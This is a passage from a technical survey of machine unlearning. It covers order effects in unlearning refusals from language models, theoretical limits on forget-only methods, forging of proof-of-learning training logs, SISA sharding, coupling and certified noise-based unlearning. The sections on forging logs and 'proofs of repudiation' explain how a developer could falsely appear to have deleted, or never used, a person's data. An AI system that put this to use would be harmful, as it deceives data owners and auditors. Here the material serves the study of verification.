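|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.85 | 2.18 | 1.79 |
| Second | 7.20 | 2.21 | 1.65 |
| Third | 8.22 | 3.45 | 1.73 |
| Last | 2.92 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. It held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. They count only one exception, but their scores show two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model with the refusals last, gradient ascent even made refusals slightly more likely than before.

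The one-weight models behave the same way. The first step of gradient ascent moves the model that saw $x^*$ last by only 0.75, compared with 1 for the other model, because a model that already fits an example well has a small gradient on it. This probably explains part of the behavior of language models but not all of it, since Yu and colleagues found pairs of Llama models that gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged during it.

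The side effects also varied with the order. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy after unlearning on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Gradient ascent raised the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy by about 6 points when the refusals had come first and lowered it by more than 22 when they had come third. The 13-billion-weight Llama model improved in every order, by 12 to 36 points.

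A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one answer would also suppress a differently worded version of it. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained it with the responses in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. The other wording also became unlikely in the two orders where the target wording had come first in training. In the other four, the model could still comply using the other wording. A developer who tested only the target wording would have judged the unlearning successful in all six cases.

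None of these experiments included a retrained model, so they can't measure how far any version was from the target. They show that the same method, applied to models with the same data and target, gives very different results. Most of the comparisons use a single run for each order, which would be a serious problem if the differences were small, but gaps of more than 20 points are well beyond the usual variation between fine-tuning runs.

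### Stage order is not a seed

The order of training stages differs from a random seed because a developer chooses the order, normally knows it, and can use it again when retraining. Stage order therefore doesn't have to widen the range of acceptable retrained models. Changing the seed gives different retrained models even when the stage order is fixed.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of order from the effect of the seed by repeating the experiment with four seeds, though only on the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. For each order, the results from different seeds were close together during the first few unlearning steps and then spread out steadily. Seeds therefore don't explain the early differences between orders. The later spread is expected from the formula for $\Delta_t$, because its derivation doesn't depend on why the two models differed initially. Gradient ascent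 should amplify differences between seeds just as it amplifies differences between orders.

The paper concludes that, for a model trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only gradients from the forget set, it works without knowing the training history, and it achieves retrain equivalence. The paper excludes methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods, which come with a proof but need more access to the model or its data. Many popular methods for language models mix in retained text to protect the model's other abilities, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

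### Information that training throws away

Knowing the training order would not always be enough. Radić and colleagues consider a broader class of forget-only methods, which receive the finished model and the forget set and may use them in any way. Even with unlimited computing power, such a method can fail because the information it needs is no longer available.

Suppose a spam filter scores every message and blocks any that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known spam. One company's spam scores 5, 6 and 70, and another's scores 5, 60 and 70, so both filters learn a threshold of 5. If both companies then delete the message that scored 5, retraining gives a threshold of 6 for the first and 60 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same input in both cases, the threshold of 5 and the deleted message, which isn't enough to determine the new threshold.

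Randomising the answer doesn't help. Let $p$ be the probability that the method returns a threshold below 30. The second company's retrained filter never has such a threshold, so (ε, δ)-indistinguishability requires $p \le \delta$. The first company's retrained filter always has one, so it also requires $1 - p \le \delta$. Adding the two inequalities gives $\delta \ge \frac{1}{2}$, however large ε is, so the guarantee is useless because it can fail half the time.

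Radić and colleagues prove a similar bound with Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. They allow an unlearning method to add noise to its output, but require it to leave the model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Without that condition, a method could pass by returning the same useless model every time.

Their most striking case is the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. A simple linear version computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ for an input with two features and uses the sign as the label. Training picks the shortest vector $w$ for which the result is at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one. Take a positive forget example at (0.5, 0) and two possible retain sets:

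| | Retain set 1 | Retain set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Negative example | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| $w$ before deletion | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| $w$ after retraining | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The forget example requires $w_1$ to be at least 2, and (2, 0) then satisfies all the other examples, so both datasets produce the same model. Without the forget example, the two retrained vectors are at right angles, so the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs if inputs are spread evenly around the origin. The seed and the order of training don't affect this, because the SVM has only one solution for each dataset.

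Moving all the points closer to the origin makes the two retrained vectors longer and pushes them further apart, without limit. Radić and colleagues conclude that no useful forget-only method can meet any fixed finite bound for every SVM dataset, even when deleting only one example. The gap can grow without limit because $w$ can be arbitrarily long, although its length has no effect on the labels. If the SVM returned only a direction, the gap would no longer grow, but the right angle would remain.

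They also show that such cases exist for any learner that minimises its training errors, provided a limited number of examples can single out each rule it might learn. That proof uses a forget set large enough to outweigh all the retained data, far larger than one person's deletion request. The SVM example is more worrying because it needs only one deletion.

### How much a model would have to store

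A learner could avoid the problem by storing more about its training data. At the extreme, a model that contained a full copy of the data could always be retrained without the forget set. Radić and colleagues calculate the minimum extra information a forget-only method needs.

For a threshold like the spam filter's, with $N$ possible positions and $n$ examples, the ordinary model holds about $\log(N/n)$ bits of information about the data in this construction. Supporting deletions of up to $m$ examples takes about $m\log(N/n)$ bits if the method must make almost no errors. With a million positions, 1,000 examples and up to 100 deletions, that is roughly 1,000 bits instead of 10. A request could delete any number of the lowest-scoring spam messages up to 100, so the method needs the position of each message that could become the new lowest. A single threshold cannot hold this information, so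 the developer would have to store it alongside the threshold.

Ridge regression, in its ordinary single-stage form, can lose even more. Suppose the model fits one number to each category of customer, and a category has $C$ examples labelled +1 and $C$ labelled −1. The labels cancel, so the fitted number is 0 whatever $C$ is. After one +1 example is gone, retraining gives

$$-\frac{1}{2C - 1 + \lambda}$$

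where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With $\lambda = 1$, the answer is −1/2 if $C$ was 1 and −1/6 if $C$ was 3. The original model contains only a zero and no trace of $C$. In this case, though, the developer would have to keep just one extra count per category. Radić and colleagues find similar gaps for simplified forms of principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most, and of matrix completion, which fills in missing entries in a table.

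These worst-case results rule out a forget-only method that works for every dataset and request with these learners, but a particular deletion may still be easy. Forget-only methods can succeed when the request barely affects the model, when other data can replace the retain set, or when the goal is weaker than matching retraining. The bounds also don't apply if the developer still has the retained data, copies of the model saved during training, or summary statistics like the counts above.

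The question is still open for large neural networks. Radić and colleagues have not calculated their bounds for modern architectures. These networks are known to memorise a good deal of their training data, so they may already contain much of the information a forget-only method would need, but nobody has shown how to extract it in a form that supports a guarantee.

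## Can a model's weights prove that data was removed?

Thudi and colleagues argue that neither the finished weights nor a training log can prove that a company never used certain data. Later researchers agree about the weights but dispute the claim about logs.

### The training log

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a kind of training record called a proof of learning. During training, the developer saves the weights at many points, along with the examples in each minibatch and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier can then load the weights from before a step, repeat the step with the listed minibatch, and compare the result with the next weights in the log. The distance between the two is the verification error,

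$$v_t = \lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, B_t) \rVert$$

where $B_t$ is the listed minibatch and $g(w_t, B_t)$ is the weights that the verifier gets from it. Honest logs rarely give exactly zero, because GPUs can round differently from run to run, so the verifier accepts any error below a small threshold.

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a whole training history that leads to them. A company faking a deletion has a much easier job because it already has a real history and only needs to change the steps that used Anna's photo, which is 20 steps if training made 20 passes over the data.

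### Forging a log

A gradient step depends only on the average gradient of its minibatch, and different minibatches can have the same average. Take a model with two weights, both equal to 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and two photos per minibatch:

| Minibatch | Gradient of one photo | Gradient of the other | Average | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | (4, 1) | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
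| Chloe and Dev | (3, 0) | (1, 4) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The company can write "Chloe and Dev" in the log instead of "Anna and Ben" and leave the weights unchanged. A verifier who repeats the step will find no error. An approximate match may also pass. If Dev's gradient were (1.002, 4), the verification error would be 0.0005, below a threshold of 0.001.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. If the company can forge every step that used Anna's photo, it gets a log without the photo that still leads to the original model. Some earlier researchers counted a model as unlearned if training without the forget set could have produced its weights, or weights close to them. By that definition, the company has unlearned the photo without changing the model.

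Large minibatches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If the examples come independently from the same source, the chance that a minibatch's update is further than $a$ from the expected update is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,a^2}$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in the minibatch and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the update from a single example. Two minibatches that are both within $a$ of the expected update are within $2a$ of each other. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, the chance of a miss is at most 10% for 1,000 examples and 1% for 10,000.

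Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forging is possible at any threshold above zero if the company can choose the minibatch size and keep adding new data. But the guarantee is weak at realistic minibatch sizes. With the same numbers, a 90% chance of forging every step of a 1,000-step log would require minibatches of about a million examples.

They also tested the method on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they sampled random minibatches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the verification error was about $10^{-6}$. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. They left open what error threshold a verifier should use, and the later dispute is mostly about that.

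### Denying that the data was ever used

A company could also use a forged log to deny that it trained on Anna's photo, even if a membership inference test suggests that it did. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, propose answering such a test with a "proof of repudiation", a log showing that the company could have obtained almost the same model without the photo. They argue that this would be enough to raise reasonable doubt in court.

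They reduced the computation the method needs by reusing each forged minibatch for many examples. They counted a repudiation as valid if membership tests gave the same answers for the original model and the one the forged log produces. By this measure, they could deny using at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. This measure is generous because a forged log can pass a membership test and still fail a strict check of its individual steps.

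The method fails for unusual examples. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, an example's gradient is a multiple of its input. If all the other inputs lie in a plane and Anna's lies outside it, no other single example can reproduce her gradient. Kong and colleagues prove this for minibatches of one example and expect similar problems with outliers in general. They note that people from minority groups, whose data is often poorly represented, remain exposed to membership tests. For the same reason, a company would find it hardest to deny having used these people's data.

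### How good the forgeries are

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues object that an approximate match is not a real forgery. Their paper *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable, meaning that no other set of examples in the data produces exactly the same update. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. Baluta has presented the test as a way to resolve copyright disputes over training data.

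An exact test requires the verifier to reproduce honest steps with no error at all. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured when that is possible. These are the largest errors they found when they honestly repeated training steps of a digit classifier, with 100 images per minibatch:

| GPU used for checking | Normal mode | Deterministic mode |
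|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | $10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Different model | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

A threshold of zero, which requires the weights to match exactly, works only if the verifier has the original hardware and software and the developer trained in deterministic mode. Otherwise, it would reject honest developers.

Thudi and colleagues' error of $10^{-6}$ is about 100 times the honest error on the same type of GPU. Suliman and colleagues ran the known attacks on several kinds of model and also found errors larger than the honest ones. When the forger had to replace every example in a minibatch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in most number formats. They were still about 100 times the largest honest error in bfloat16, a low-precision format in which honest errors are also larger.

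Replacing a single example is easier, but the results were inconsistent. With bfloat16 and minibatches of 100, some forgeries had errors no larger than honest ones. With higher-precision numbers, the errors were about ten to nearly 100,000 times as large as honest ones. A model that already fits an example well has a small gradient on it, so a forger can easily find a replacement. Early in training, the gradients are often large and there may be no good match. Anna's photo appears in every pass, including the first, so a verifier would benefit from checking the early steps.

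Choosing a threshold is still difficult. A verifier who sets it at $10^{-8}$, after testing on one type of GPU, may reject an honest log from another type. Raising it to $10^{-6}$ would fix that but might let through forgeries as good as those of Thudi and colleagues. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, states that forged records with errors as low as $10^{-6}$ pass easily, but this is true only if the threshold is at least $10^{-6}$.

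Even an honest replay of the whole training run drifts from the original unless the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, as it is in the software of Donaghy and colleagues. Baluta and colleagues found that small errors grow during training and produce clearly different final models. The usual check of single steps doesn't reveal this because the verifier reloads the saved weights before every step.

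### Making up the data

Suliman and colleagues prove that made-up training examples don't help a forger when each minibatch contains one example. They show that in a fully connected network, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, two different examples with ordinary labels never have the same gradient. In a network with one layer, for example, the gradient for the constant terms is the prediction error for each category, and the gradient for the other weights is that error multiplied by the input, so dividing the second by the first recovers the input.

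Averaging over a larger minibatch loses this information. Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many altered minibatches have exactly the same gradient as the original if

$$d\,b > d_1(d + b)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an input, $b$ is the minibatch size and $d_1$ is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. For 32 digit images of 784 pixels each and a layer of eight neurons, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact forgeries exist. The catch is that their pixel values may be impossible, such as negative brightness or values between the permitted levels. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a forgery made of valid images and suspect that none exists, but they haven't proved it.

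Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacements are. Under some assumptions about the loss, the volume of the set of examples whose gradients match a given one to within a tolerance $a$ shrinks at least as fast as

$$a^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $r$ is a number smaller than $d$ that depends on the model. With $d = 12$ and $r = 2$, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 100,000. A forger who searches deliberately could still find a match, since a rare example is not an impossible one. But Dixit and colleagues argue that it would look very unlike natural data, so statistical tests on the logged minibatches could expose it.

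Forging a log is therefore difficult, because real examples usually leave errors that are too large and invented ones may not look like real data. That makes logs better evidence than Thudi and colleagues suggested, at least when the forger uses known attacks and the verifier is careful. But a log that passes verification shows only which examples the company used after the first saved weights. If those weights weren't random, Anna's photo could have influenced the model before the log began.

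### One model and a distribution of models

None of these replies helps someone who has only the finished weights. The two spam filters described earlier had the same threshold, 5, although they were trained on different messages. If the second company deletes the message that scored 60, the threshold should stay at 5, so leaving the filter unchanged is correct unlearning. Unchanged weights therefore cannot prove whether the company removed the data's influence.

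Thudi and colleagues extend their argument to distributions of models, pointing out that someone who can choose how to sample minibatches could make training without Anna's photo produce the same distribution of checkpoints as training with it. This is less convincing, because exact unlearning compares the method with a fixed retraining procedure that picks minibatches at random. If five photos remain after the deletion, that procedure picks Chloe and Dev for a given minibatch one time in ten, so a forger who picks them whenever they are needed for the log is running a different procedure.

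Forging doesn't invalidate the definition of unlearning as a match between distributions, but no single model can prove that a company met that definition. Similarly, although a fair die and a loaded die have different probabilities, both can land on six, so one roll can't show which die someone threw. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, but add that someone must still check that the company used one.

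### Auditing the procedure

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can credibly claim only that it ran a particular procedure, and that an outsider must be able to check this claim. That seems right for finished weights. An audit would have to establish both that the procedure removes the data's influence and that the company ran it.

According to Thudi and colleagues, a company forbidden to change its log could still write a new one. Even if it had to prove that each calculation used the listed examples, it could run a real calculation on examples picked to imitate Anna's photo. Thudi and colleagues suggest also checking where the data came from. Before training starts, the auditor could also choose the seed that fixes the order of the examples. Forging relies on picking minibatches after seeing the updates they need to match, so a fixed order would remove most of the forger's freedom.

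Another problem is that showing Anna the log would reveal everyone else's data. A regulator could inspect it for her and cover the cost, which few individuals could afford. Or the company could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and adds defences against two known attacks. One searches random minibatches, and the other replaces each forgotten example with its nearest neighbour in the same category.

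*ZK-APEX* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for approximate unlearning of personalised models on users' own devices. The device first commits to its current model by publishing a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then applies an agreed unlearning step and proves that it did so correctly. The proof doesn't show that the step works, so the method relies on separate tests of forgetting. For example, a company could prove that it had run gradient ascent, but the resulting model might still be far from a retrained one. The proof also doesn't show that anyone deleted the old model, and *ZK-APEX* acknowledges that a copy may remain on the device.

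## Which procedures remove data exactly or provably when training is random?

Retraining from scratch on the retain set, with a fresh seed, is exact by definition but takes a lot of compute. A developer can use less by collecting requests and retraining once for all of them, but then people wait longer for their data to be removed.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining cheaper with a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It limits how far an example's influence can spread:

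1. The developer splits the training data at random into, say, 20 shards, with each example in only one of them.
2. A separate model trains on each shard. The models never exchange gradients or weights.
3. Within a shard, training starts on a small slice of the data and adds another slice at each stage. The developer saves the weights before each addition.
4. To classify a new image, all 20 models vote.

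When Anna asks for deletion, the developer finds the shard and slice that hold her photo, loads the weights saved before that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there. The other 19 models never used the photo, so they stay unchanged. This unlearning is exact relative to SISA training without the photo, which differs from training one large model without it.

With $S$ shards, a single deletion request requires retraining on about $1/S$ of the data. Slicing saves much less because each stage trains on all the slices so far, so the late stages take the longest, and almost every deletion requires repeating them. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that slicing speeds up a single deletion by at most 1.5 times on average.

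The savings shrink as requests accumulate, because they hit different shards. If the developer handles $K$ randomly spread requests together, the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K$$

With 20 shards, that is 5% for one request, 34% for eight and 95% for 60. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears once there are more than about three times as many requests as shards. These are their main results, with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

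| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per category, so each of the 20 models gets only about 64, and combining their votes doesn't make up for that. Starting from a model already trained on public data helps a lot. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from an ImageNet model and split CIFAR-100 into ten shards, ordinary accuracy fell by about 4 points. This works only if nobody asks to delete any of the public data.

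They argue that few deletion requests are likely in practice, citing an analysis of requests to Google that suggests about one per million examples. At that rate, a dataset of a billion examples would still get about a thousand requests, far too many for 20 shards to handle in one batch. They also suggest grouping people who are likely to ask for deletion in small shards, but warn that this could make the predictions less fair.

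### Requests that depend on the published model

The proof for SISA assumes that the choice of deletions does not depend on how the data happened to be split. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, point out that this assumption can fail once the developer publishes a model, because people may ask for deletion in response to what the model reveals. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of security researchers who demonstrate a privacy attack on a minority group, whose members then ask for deletion. One round of deletions might also lead to another. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the examples most exposed to membership inference left other examples more exposed.

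Gupta and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the data contains two copies each of 300 examples, split at random among three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for any example in its shard and a blank for everything else. The majority vote is right only if the two copies landed in different shards, which happens two thirds of the time, so the ensemble labels about 200 of the 300 examples correctly.

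Someone now asks to delete exactly those 200. Both copies of each remaining example are in the same shard, so the ensemble gets all 100 wrong. Full retraining would split the remaining data again and get about two thirds of them right. SISA retrains the affected models but leaves the remaining examples in their old shards, so its distribution of models is very different from the one full retraining would produce.

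They also attacked SISA with real image classifiers on three datasets, using two or six shards and publishing all the models. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the right label. The attacker then deleted every example guessed to be in the first half of the shards. After full retraining, the models from those shards would be less accurate than the rest exactly half the time. With SISA, the frequency differed from one half on all three datasets.

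Their repair is to hide the random split. They prove that a version of SISA keeps its guarantee if everything the developer publishes is differentially private with respect to the training procedure's random choices. The developer keeps the models secret and answers each query with a slightly randomised vote. Every answer still reveals a little about the split, so the developer has to keep a running total and retrain everything with a new split when it reaches a limit. If $\varepsilon$ is the total allowance and $\varepsilon_q$ is the amount each answer uses, the number of answers between full retrainings is

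$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon_q^2 \ln(1/\delta)}$$

rounded down. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\varepsilon_q = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the developer would have to retrain after 27 answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, though, a modest amount of noise during training was enough to defeat the attack and cost only a little accuracy. That is encouraging, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

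Masked replay has this problem because it reuses the original run's seed, but full retraining with a new seed avoids it because its random choices come after the deletion request.

### Coupling

Randomness can also reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning. Suppose a training procedure has only two possible results, heads and tails, and gives heads with probability 0.5 if Anna's photo is in the data and 0.45 if it isn't. When she asks for deletion, the developer keeps the result if it was tails. If it was heads, the developer keeps it with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to tails. The final probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, exactly the same as after retraining, but the result changes only 5% of the time.

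The same trick works for any number of possible models. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that training with the photo produces model $w$, and $Q(w)$ the probability that training without it does. The developer keeps $w$ with probability $Q(w)/P(w)$, or always if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise, the developer picks a replacement from the models that are more likely without the photo, in proportion to $Q(w) - P(w)$. Every model then ends up with probability $Q(w)$, and the chance of needing a replacement is

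$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_w |P(w) - Q(w)|$$

This is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For the coin, it is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. No exact method can change the model less often than this. A pairing of two random results that achieves this minimum is a maximal coupling.

A developer who left the coin alone would achieve approximate unlearning with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05. Coupling achieves exact unlearning by occasionally changing the coin's result.

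For a neural network, nobody can calculate $P$ and $Q$ directly. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by adding Gaussian noise to every training step, which gives a formula for how likely each step was to produce the weights it did. During training, the developer saves the weights and the minibatch at every step. After a deletion request, the developer finds the steps that used the deleted example and replaces it in each with another example picked at random. The developer then uses the formula to calculate how likely the saved weights would have been with the new minibatch, divided by how likely they were with the old one. As with the coin, the developer keeps the saved weights with a probability equal to that ratio.

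If every step passes, the finished model stays unchanged. If a step fails, the developer adjusts the weights at that step and retrains from there. The check takes little compute because it covers only the steps that used the deleted example.

The parameter $\rho$ sets how often retraining is needed. With $\rho = 0.01$, 100 deletion requests cost about as much as one retraining. A smaller $\rho$ makes the model less accurate, because each example can then have less effect on the result. For convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, Ullah and colleagues prove that the extra training loss is at most about

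$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, leaving out constants. For a million examples, this is 0.001 when $\rho = 1$ and 0.01 when $\rho = 0.01$. They also prove that $\rho$ can't usefully be smaller than about $1/n$. If replacing one example changes the distribution of models by much less than $1/n$, replacing all of them changes it by much less than 1, so the model has learned almost nothing from its data.

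Ullah and colleagues' step-by-step check is not a maximal coupling, so it leads to retraining more often than necessary. The excess is a factor that grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 100 in a run of 10,000 steps. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) constructs nearly maximal couplings, but only for certain learning algorithms.

The method stays exact for neural networks, but the proof that the model will be accurate no longer applies. Unusual examples, which have large gradients, are more likely to trigger retraining. Like amnesiac unlearning, the method has to store something as large as the model for every training step.

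Like SISA's guarantee, coupling's holds only if the deletion request doesn't depend on the published result. If Anna asks for deletion only when that result is heads, the developer then keeps heads with probability 0.9, while retraining would give heads with probability only 0.45.

### Certificates from added noise

Certified methods are not exact, but they mask the deleted data's remaining influence with random noise. Gupta and colleagues describe such methods for simple models, developed by Guo, Neel, Sekhari and their respective colleagues. These methods find weights close to the best ones for the retain set, then add enough noise to mask the remaining error. They add the noise after the deletion request, so a requester who has studied the published model can't exploit it.

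Guo's method first moves the weights closer to the retrained ones. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, it does this with a single Newton step, which divides the slope of the loss by its curvature to estimate the distance to the minimum. In the one-weight model with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$ and examples 4 and 2, minimizing the total loss gives $w = 3$. When the developer deletes the 4, the remaining loss has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1 at $w = 3$, so the Newton step lowers $w$ by 1 to the retrained value of 2. The step is exact here because the loss is a parabola, but with other losses it misses by a little.

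The developer then needs a proven upper limit, Δ, on the distance to the retrained weights, without knowing what those weights are. If the curvature of the loss is at least $m$ in every direction and at every point, there is only one minimum, and

$$\lVert w - w_r \rVert \le \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{m}$$

where $w_r$ is the retrained weights and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the retain set at the current weights $w$. A gradient of length 0.001 and a minimum curvature of 0.1 give Δ = 0.01.

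Finally, the developer adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the usual formula for its standard deviation:

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With Δ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 0.097. The unlearned weights are compared with retrained weights that have received the same noise. For a single weight, the two distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of about 0.097 and centres at most 0.01 apart. They overlap almost completely, with a total variation distance of at most about 4%.

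The noise per weight doesn't depend on the number of weights, $d$, but the typical length of the whole noise vector is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. This is about 1 for a logistic regression with 100 weights and about 97 for a network with a million, which is nearly 10,000 times the distance the noise is meant to hide. If the network's weights are typically around 0.05 in size, the weight vector's length is only about 50, so the noise would overwhelm it. The developer can't reduce the noise by adding it only in the direction of the retrained weights, because that direction is unknown.

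Proving Δ is also much harder for a deep network, because its loss has many minima and the curvature is zero or negative in some directions. A small gradient therefore doesn't mean that the retrained weights are nearby. One workaround, which Bourtoule and colleagues attribute to Guo and colleagues, is to train most of the network on public data and unlearn only from a simple final layer.

In another approach, called Langevin unlearning, Chien and colleagues add noise throughout training. The weights then never settle at one point, but their probability distribution does settle down. After a deletion, the developer continues the noisy training on the retain set, and the distribution drifts toward the one that retraining would give. Results of this kind usually bound the remaining gap by a Rényi divergence. Hsu and colleagues give the conversion: a bound of $\varepsilon_R$ at order $\alpha$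 implies (ε, δ)-indistinguishability with

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_R + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}$$

For $\varepsilon_R = 0.1$, $\alpha = 50$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.33. But the proof requires a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the developer must know that limit to choose the noise. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) say in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that this effectively rules out modern networks.

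Training with differential privacy from the start limits each example's influence on the model, but the guarantee weakens as more people ask for deletion. If ε is 0.1 for one example, it is 10 for a group of 100, so removing the group could change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

A certificate of unlearning doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate, since a method that replaced every weight with random noise would also qualify. Unless ε and δ are both zero, some differences can remain between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models, for instance in their behavior on slightly altered inputs, as Hsu and colleagues show.

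### Certificates for neural networks

Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by limiting the size of the weights. Before unlearning, they shrink the original weight vector, if necessary, to a length of at most $C_0$. Doing the same to a retrained model would leave the two at most $2C_0$ apart, whatever happened in training. This bound on Δ is easy to prove but very large. With $C_0 = 20$, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, adding all the noise at once would require σ of about 194 on every weight.

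They therefore spread the noise over many steps of training on the retain set. In one version, each step limits the length of the gradient, shrinks the weights slightly and adds noise. With more steps, it matters less whether the process started from the original model or a retrained one. Once the certificate holds, ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set restores lost accuracy, and it can't weaken the guarantee because it never uses the forget set.

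The experiment used CIFAR-10, with a random 10% of the data as the forget set, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table gives the number of passes over the data needed to reach a given accuracy. Model clipping, a second version, limits the length of the weights at each step instead of the length of the gradient.

| Accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
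| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The network had only 20,000 weights, and even 50% accuracy is poor for CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers get more than 90% right. The savings also shrink as the target rises. In one run, 30 noisy steps cut accuracy to almost zero, and fine-tuning then took about one pass to overtake retraining. So the method is closer to retraining from a better starting point than to making a small correction to a finished model.

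Unlearning was also applied to a larger network pretrained on public images, but only to three new layers at the end. The certificate covers the whole model because the public part never used the forget set. On CIFAR-10, unlearning reached 85% accuracy in nine passes, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100 in 50 passes, even with the far weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

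The method does much worse when applied to a whole modern network. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, tested it on a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover in 300 further steps of fine-tuning.

They also explain why a guarantee this broad is hard to combine with a large saving. The proof covers any two starting points, including a network with random weights. Suppose that unlearning from the original model takes $T$ steps and gives an inaccurate model 10% of the time. Starting from random weights, the same $T$ steps would then give an inaccurate model at most

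$$e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.10 + 2\delta$$

of the time, or about 27% with ε = 1. The procedure would therefore be a way of training from scratch in $T$ steps that works at least 73% of the time. If $T$ is far smaller than the number of steps retraining needs, this is a contradiction. The argument doesn't rule out modest savings like those in the table, because the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ leaves some room and ordinary retraining may not be the fastest way to train.

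One of two changes Dolgova and Stich propose is to divide the weights into blocks (more precisely, perpendicular directions) and add noise to one block at a time. The noise per weight stays the same, but with ten blocks, the noise vector added in each step is about a third as long as it would be if every block received noise at once. The network can then adjust before the next block receives noise.

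The other change replaces the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. The estimate comes from ten pairs of models trained with the same starting weights and seeds. In each pair, one model was trained on all the data, and the other on a version where retained examples replaced the deleted ones.
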